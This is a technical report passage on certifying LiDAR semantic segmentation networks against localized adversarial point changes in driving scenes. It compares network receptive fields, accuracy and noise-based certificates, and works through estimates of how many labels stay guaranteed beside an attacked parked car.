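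The results don't suggest that a smaller receptive field protects the labels inside it. PointASNL, which combines nearby and distant points, was the hardest of the five networks to fool, and PointNet was the easiest, although it was restricted to one block. A strict limit on the receptive field's radius guarantees that a changed point cannot affect distant labels, but the labels on the parked car itself need a different kind of certificate.

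Later attacks changed other parts of the input, and which networks are most vulnerable seems to depend on the attack. Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, found Cylinder3D the most vulnerable network, but it came third of five in the tests of Zhu and colleagues. Mahima, Perera and colleagues also found that points on the ground were especially easy to mislabel and that attacks transferred less well to networks that work directly on points.

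### Tiles and patches

The blocks that Zhu and colleagues used suggest a way to strictly limit a changed point's reach in any network. If software cuts the scan into tiles at fixed positions and runs the network on each tile alone, changes in one tile can't affect labels in another. This works for Point Transformer V3 and even for PointNet. Centring, point caps and global pooling don't spread changes between tiles as long as they use only the points of one tile. An attacker confined to a 2-metre square affects only one 15-metre tile in three quarters of all positions, and never more than four.

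Points near the edge of a tile lose the context on the other side. If a tile boundary cuts through a car, the network may mistake the bumper for a wall. Overlapping tiles would give these points more context, but would also let a changed point affect labels farther away. Small tiles can also be slow. Tang and colleagues calculated that PVCNN, an older network, would need 244 windows to cover a scene of 100 by 100 metres in fine detail, which takes about 35 seconds. SPVCNN's type of layer processed the whole scene in 85 milliseconds.

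A more extreme version gives each point its own small patch. The network receives only the points within a chosen distance and returns a label for that point. The designer therefore sets the reach directly, and the network can be small enough for exact verification.

Such networks have to be small because verification is slow. 3DCertify took at least 56 seconds on average to certify one 64-point object against rotations. At that speed, certifying one patch for each of 120,000 points would take about 78 days. To finish a scan in an hour, the verifier would have to certify each label in no more than 0.03 seconds. Voxels would reduce the work, because all points in the same voxel could share a patch and a label. The verifier could also prioritize the most important labels, such as those near the car's planned path.

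A patch with a radius of 1 metre may contain enough information to recognize a pole or a tree trunk, but a flat patch could be road, pavement or a parking area. The network can also receive the point's own position relative to the sensor without extending the reach of a changed point's influence. This helps because, for example, a flat surface far below the sensor is more likely to be ground than a car roof. Height above an estimated ground plane would be more informative on a hill, but the estimate usually depends on the whole scan, so an attacker could shift it by changing distant points.

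### The cost in accuracy

Strict radii on the scale of 10 metres don't seem to reduce accuracy much. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* compares ten networks, all retrained with the same procedure. The table shows mean IoU in percent for some of them on SemanticKITTI and on nuScenes, another set of street scans, recorded with a sparser sensor. "Living beings" means pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists together.

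| Network | Strict radius | SemanticKITTI, all classes | SemanticKITTI, living beings | nuScenes, all classes | nuScenes, living beings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | Yes | 64.3 | 83.5 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| SPVCNN | Yes | 65.3 | 83.2 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| FRNet (range image) | No | 66.0 | 55.6 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| WaffleIron | No | 65.8 | 83.2 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Point Transformer V3 | No | not tested | not tested | 78.4 | 82.8 |

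On SemanticKITTI, SPVCNN is less than 1 percentage point behind the most accurate network, and the two voxel networks do as well as any other network on living beings. The gap is wider on nuScenes, where Point Transformer V3 leads MinkowskiNet by 4.9 percentage points overall and by 6.5 on living beings. On a fast graphics card, Point Transformer V3 processed 4.1 scans per second and MinkowskiNet processed 21.3.

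MinkowskiNet also gave the best results on scans from a city that none of the networks had trained on, but its mean IoU was only 32.5 percent after training on nuScenes and 33.3 percent after training on SemanticKITTI. Two range-image networks, CENet and FRNet, scored about 3 percent after training on SemanticKITTI, whose sensor differs from the one in the new city. Part of the difference could be because a distance in pixels, unlike one in metres, depends on the sensor.

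These comparisons aren't controlled tests of locality, because the networks differ in many other ways. The figures are also for networks with a reach of roughly 10 metres, which may be too long to protect much of a street. A controlled test would compare versions of one network with reaches of 2, 4 and 10 metres, trained in the same way. No such comparison for LiDAR scans seems to have been published.

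Tang and colleagues give indirect evidence that some classes could tolerate a shorter reach. They argue that voxel networks need aggressive downsampling to get a large receptive field, and that the resulting 0.8-metre voxels blur small objects. Their network adds a fine branch for individual points. On the SemanticKITTI test set, it raised the IoU for persons from 60.9 to 65.7 percent and for motorcyclists from 18.7 to 43.7 percent, though part of this gain came from an automated architecture search. Since the fine branch adds detail but very little reach, these classes may depend more on detail than on distant context.

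Networks probably need more context to label large flat surfaces. Li and colleagues give road and sidewalk as an example of classes that networks tend to confuse even in good weather, and a shorter reach would remove clues such as a distant kerb or the width of the surface. A car also relies on these classes to plan its path. A designer could keep a long reach for ground labels and use a second network with a short reach for cars and pedestrians, but this would mean running two networks.

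A limited reach also helps only when the disturbance is concentrated in one place. Interference between LiDAR sensors scatters false measurements over the scan, so nearly every receptive field contains some. In the same benchmark, simulated interference lowered MinkowskiNet's mean IoU on nuScenes from 73.5 to 26.6 percent, while that of HARP-NeXt, which combines a range image with other representations, fell only from 77.1 to 67.3 percent. On SemanticKITTI, the same kind of interference lowered MinkowskiNet's mean IoU by only 6 percentage points, which suggests that the training data and the sensor matter at least as much as the network's design.

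## A worked driving scene: changed points beside one parked car

If changed points can affect only nearby labels, an attacker beside one parked car can't change labels at the far end of the street. How many labels this protects depends on where the points of a scan lie. As of October 2026, no published certificate appears to cover the labels of a whole driving scan. Fischer et al. and Massena et al. tested certificates on street scenes, but those certificates are for camera images.

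Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, come closest with LiDAR data. They certify a network that labels each pixel of a street view as road or not road, using a camera image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. The network runs on 100 random samples, each with 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, and each pixel gets the label predicted most often. The attacker may change a limited number of pixels in each image to any value. When the attacker changes the same number in both images, certifying a label requires at least half of all possible samples to contain no changed pixel, even if all 100 predictions agree. This holds for up to about 30 changed pixels per image, but a cardboard sign near the car would cover thousands.

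The estimates below are original to this report. They combine published measurements of a LiDAR sensor with the 9.1-metre reach of a small voxel network, and nobody has tested them on real scans.

### The scan and the attacker

SemanticKITTI is a convenient model because its statistics are public. *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019) reports 4,549 million points in 43,552 scans from a rotating sensor with 64 laser beams, an average of about 104,000 points per scan. *A Preprocessing and Postprocessing Voxel-based Method for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Improvement* (2024) gives about 120,000. The limit is roughly 130,000, since the sensor collects 1.3 million points per second and turns ten times per second, according to Geiger, Lenz and Stiller, who made the original recordings. We use 120,000 here, but the percentages do not depend on this choice.

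The points are spread very unevenly with distance from the sensor. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Hungry for 3D LiDAR Data for Semantic Segmentation?*, counted the labelled points of SemanticKITTI by distance. The first two columns of this table come from their counts, and the other columns apply them to a scan of 120,000 points.

| Distance from the sensor | Share of points | Points in the scan | Points per square metre of ground |
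|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 62.5% | 75,000 | 239 |
| 10 to 30 m | 33.2% | 39,800 | 16 |
| 30 to 50 m | 4.2% | 5,100 | 1 |

The scene is 100 by 100 metres with the sensor in the middle, so it contains almost every point. The attacker can add, remove or move any number of points, at any height, within a 2-metre-wide square of ground beside a parked car. Zhu and colleagues hid a real parked car with three pieces of cardboard, so this kind of attacker is realistic. The network has 5-centimetre voxels and a reach of 9.1 metres along each axis, and we assume the surrounding software has no step that connects distant points.

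### Four percent of the area, half of the points

A label can change only if its point lies within 9.1 metres of the attacker's square along both ground axes. These points fill a larger square with sides of

2 + 2 × 9.1 = 20.2 metres.

The region within reach of the changed points covers 408 square metres, or 4.1 percent of the scene. Including the layers that merge and split voxels extends the reach to between 9.85 and 10.6 metres, which raises the share to between 4.7 and 5.4 percent. A real certificate would need the exact reach of the network in use.

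To convert area into points, we lay the 20.2-metre square over the distance bands and assume the points in each band are evenly spread. If the attacker's square is centred 5 metres from the sensor, the 20.2-metre square covers 81 percent of the inner disc. The covered part contains 50.7 percent of all points, and the part of the square beyond 10 metres adds another 2 percent.

| Distance from the sensor to the attacker's square | Share of the area within reach | Share of the points within reach |
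|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4.1% | 53% |
| 10 m | 4.1% | 35% |
| 20 m | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| 40 m | 4.1% | 0.3% |

The certificate therefore guarantees 47 percent of the labels if the parked car is right beside the sensor and 99.7 percent if it is 40 metres away. These figures hold no matter how many points the attacker changes.

Spreading the points evenly within each band is a simplification. *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024) reports that road points in SemanticKITTI are concentrated between 5 and 10 metres from the car. Moving all the inner points into that band lowers the first figure in the last column from 53 to about 49 percent and barely changes the others. Buildings and hedges make real scans lopsided, so a count from an actual scan should replace the estimate.

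Using fewer downsampling steps in the same design would shorten the network's reach to 4.3 or 1.9 metres and protect far more labels. With the attacker's square again 5 metres from the sensor, a reach of 4.3 metres would expose 21 percent of the points instead of 53, and a reach of 1.9 metres would expose 7 percent. How much accuracy the network would lose is unknown.

### When the attacker picks the place

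So far we have assumed that we know which car the attacker is standing next to. If the attacker may choose any place, every label is within reach of some place, so the naive count is zero. But the attacker has only one square. Let M(q) be the number of points in the 20.2-metre square centred at q. For a scan of N points, the number of labels that hold is at least

N − max over q of M(q).

This is a collective certificate, and it needs no linear program because each place either can or cannot affect a given label.

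We can find the maximum by sliding the square over the scan:

1. Divide the ground into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres, which gives a million cells, and count the points in each.
2. For every cell, store the total number of points in the rectangle between that cell and one fixed corner of the scene. A single pass over the cells is enough.
3. Compute the number of points in any other rectangle from four of these totals, by adding two and subtracting two.
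4. Slide a window of 203 by 203 cells over the scene and keep the largest count.

The window is one cell wider than 20.2 metres, so it contains the square even when the square's edges fall between cell boundaries. Checking all of the window positions, about 637,000 with four look-ups each, takes a fraction of a second.

With the distance bands above, the worst place for the attacker's square is at the sensor, where it contains 64 percent of the points. The guarantee then covers about 43,000 of the 120,000 labels. An attacker can't stand inside the car that carries the sensor, so it is reasonable to exclude places close to the sensor. If the centre of the square must be at least 5 metres away, the guarantee covers about 57,000 labels. A car with a map could restrict the search further, for example to pavements and parking spaces.

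The car may receive only the attacked scan, to which an attacker can add thousands of points. The count is still valid on that scan. Every added point lies inside the attacker's square, so N and M both include it, and subtracting the largest M leaves at most the number of points outside the attacker's reach. Those points are the same in both scans. But the percentage is no longer meaningful, because the attacker can inflate the total.

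With two attackers, subtracting the largest count twice is valid but useless here, because twice 53 percent is more than the whole scan. Checking pairs of places directly is better because it counts points in overlapping areas only once. For example, two squares on opposite sides of the car, each 5 metres away, together reach 66 percent of the points. With places 2 metres apart, there are about 3.1 million pairs. Any overlap between the two 20.2-metre squares is a rectangle, so the same table of totals gives the number of points in their union. The squares have to be 2 metres wider to cover places between the grid positions.

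### The shadow behind a real object

The calculation so far leaves out the points that a real object removes. A piece of cardboard adds points where it stands, but it also blocks the laser pulses that would have passed through, so the points behind it disappear. Those points may be far outside the 2-metre square.

An object 1 metre wide and 5 metres from the sensor blocks an angle of

2 × arctan(0.5 / 5) = 11.4 degrees.

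The shadow widens with distance, and at 50 metres it is 10 metres across. The attacker changes points throughout the shadow, so any label within 9.1 metres of it may change. The region where labels may change now runs from just behind the sensor to the edge of the scene, and it widens from about 20 to 28 metres. It covers 1,346 square metres, or 13.5 percent of the scene, more than three times as much as before.

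| Distance to the object | Area within reach, without shadow | Area within reach, with shadow | Points within reach, without shadow | Points within reach, with shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4.1% | 13.5% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 m | 4.1% | 10.8% | 35% | 38% |
| 20 m | 4.1% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 40 m | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The share of points grows much less than the area because the shadow falls mostly on distant ground, where the sensor records few points. Those points may still matter to a driver. Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres straight ahead and a tall board stands 5 metres ahead, off to one side. The board is at least 15 metres from the pedestrian, too far to affect the pedestrian's labels except through its shadow. The shadow comes close enough to affect them unless the board is more than 4.7 metres to the side.

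The height of the object matters as much as its width. *Semantic Scene Completion using Local Deep Implicit Functions on LiDAR Data* (2020) notes that close to the car the sensor sees only about 2 metres above the ground, because its highest beams point only slightly upwards. If the sensor is 1.7 metres above the road and the highest beam rises by 2 degrees, a board 5 metres away has to be about 1.9 metres tall to block every beam. If the road is flat, a box 1 metre tall at the same distance casts a shadow that ends 12 metres from the sensor, so the region within reach covers 5.4 percent of the scene instead of 13.5 percent.

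Finding the worst place also takes a little more work, because the region has a different shape for each candidate object and a single sliding window can't cover them all. The shadow is a wedge, and a wedge widened by a fixed distance is convex, so it crosses each row of grid cells in one unbroken run. Running totals along each row then give the count with two look-ups per row. With half-metre cells and 40,000 possible places, this takes about 16 million look-ups. The runs must be rounded outwards to whole cells to keep the certificate valid.

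An object outside the scene's 100-metre square could also cast a shadow, but the shadow would fall outside the scene. More importantly, the example omits shiny or transparent objects, which can deflect pulses and create false points elsewhere. The certificate covers those points only if the threat model includes the places where they appear.

### What noise adds within reach

Labels within the attacker's reach need another certificate, and randomized smoothing is the obvious candidate. With noise of σ = 0.1 metres and a threshold of τ = 0.75, the radius from SegCertify's formula is

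0.1 × 0.674 = 0.067 metres.

All the points share this budget, so the certified movement per point shrinks as the attacker moves more of them.

| Points the attacker moves | Certified movement, if all move equally |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 mm |
| 11 | 20 mm |
| 400 | 3.4 mm |
| 120,000 | 0.2 mm |

Geiger and colleagues give the sensor's distance accuracy as 2 centimetres. If every point of a scan were off by that much, the total error would have an l2 norm of about 6.9 metres, a hundred times the certified radius. Two scans of the same empty street could therefore be too far apart for the certificate of one to cover the other. Their labels would probably still agree, because measurement errors are random and rarely point in the most harmful direction, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

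To cover 400 points that each move by 2 centimetres, the radius would have to be 0.4 metres. Reaching that radius at σ = 0.1 would require a τ so high that certification would take about 590,000 noisy copies of the scan, even if all of them agreed, compared with 65 at τ = 0.75. Keeping τ at 0.75 would require noise of about 0.6 metres, which would scatter a pedestrian's points over a space wider than the pedestrian. Even noise of 0.1 metres moves each coordinate by about two voxels, which blurs kerbs and the edges of parked cars. Nobody appears to have measured how well a LiDAR network labels scans with this much noise.

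Smoothing also slightly weakens the protection outside the square. The attacker's location is unknown, so one smoothed model has to produce all the labels, and noise can move a distant changed point within reach. A safety margin of ten standard deviations, as in the earlier calculation for Gaussian noise, adds 1 metre to the reach. The square of exposed labels then grows from 20.2 to 22.2 metres on a side and covers 4.9 percent of the scene.

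The main problem is that noise certificates don't cover added or removed points, and a board changes thousands of points. In an 11.4-degree sector, the sensor records up to about 4,100 points per turn. Roughly a fifth of these are on the road in front of the board, and the other 3,300 or so are on the board instead of whatever is behind it. If each pulse returns a point with or without the board, we can treat this as 3,300 moved points. But even if each moves only 1 metre, the l2 size of the change is 57 metres, about 850 times the certified radius.

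Voting over disjoint groups of points could in principle certify labels against these changes. For 3,300 moved points, the vote would need more than 13,200 groups of about nine points each, and nine points are too few for any network to label a street.

### What a scene-wide percentage hides

Suppose a pedestrian stands next to the parked car, 1 metre from the attacker's square, and the sensor records 100 points on the pedestrian. If the car is 20 metres from the sensor, the reach certificate guarantees about 95 percent of the labels in the scan. That share rises to 99.7 percent if the car is 40 metres away and falls to 47 percent if it is 5 metres away. None of the pedestrian's 100 labels are guaranteed at any of these distances, so the percentage mainly measures how far the attack is from the sensor.

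Shortening the network's reach wouldn't protect this pedestrian's labels unless the reach were less than a metre, and the network would then have to distinguish a person from a post using only points within that distance. The noise certificate would protect the labels that pass its vote, but only against tiny shifts of existing points. The same limits apply to the parked car's own labels.

Class imbalance can hide even larger gaps. Behley and colleagues found that road, pavement, buildings, vegetation and terrain have the most points in SemanticKITTI, while motorcyclists have a little over 100,000. Gao and colleagues counted about 2.5 billion labelled points in total, so motorcyclists make up roughly 0.004 percent of them. A method could certify none of the motorcyclist labels and still certify 99.99 percent of all points.

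Certified accuracy has the same weakness, because networks label the rare classes worst. The best network in the original SemanticKITTI tests had an IoU of 91.8 percent for road, 36.2 percent for persons and 4.7 percent for motorcyclists. All the networks did worse as distance from the sensor increased. In the example with the car 5 metres away, three quarters of the guaranteed labels belong to points more than 10 metres from the sensor, and the network is more likely to have mislabelled those points to begin with.

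*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* warns that high overall accuracy doesn't make a network suitable for driving if it does badly on pedestrians and cyclists. The same applies to certificates. Averaging over classes would help because each class would count equally, but the average would still combine results for a pedestrian beside the attacker with results for pedestrians at the other end of the street.

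Separating the labels by distance from the sensor is more informative. For the object 5 metres away, the table shows the percentage of labels in each distance band that are guaranteed to hold.

| Distance from the sensor | Changes only in the 2 m square | Changes in the square and the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 19% | 19% |
| 10 to 30 m | 94% | 80% |
| 30 to 50 m | 100% | 89% |
| Whole scan | 47% | 42% |

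The shadow lowers the total share of guaranteed labels by only 5 percentage points, but it removes about one in seven of the guarantees between 10 and 30 metres, where a moving car still has some time to react. In the nearest band, fewer than one label in five is guaranteed with or without the shadow.

Another option is to count whole objects. For a given place of attack, an object is safe if all its points are out of reach. A scan contains at most a few dozen cars and people, so software can check every object against every possible place and report how many are safe in the worst case. Suppose 30 cars are parked in two rows, one on each side of a narrow street, each car 4.5 metres long with gaps of 1 metre. Without shadows, an attacker's square can reach at most five cars in each row, so at least 20 of the 30 cars keep all their labels wherever the attacker stands. This measure is strict,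 because losing the guarantee for a few points at the edge of a car makes the whole car count as unsafe. A looser version could call an object safe if at least 90 percent of its labels hold.

For a single pedestrian, one can report the area from which an attack could change any of the person's labels. For a person about 0.6 metres wide, this is a square with sides of 20.8 metres, or 4.3 percent of the scene. For a car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres, it is 5.4 percent. Accounting for shadows adds the area between the sensor and the object. Unlike the scene-wide percentage, the figure without shadows is the same for a pedestrian at 5 metres as at 40 metres, and it can fall only if the network's reach gets shorter.
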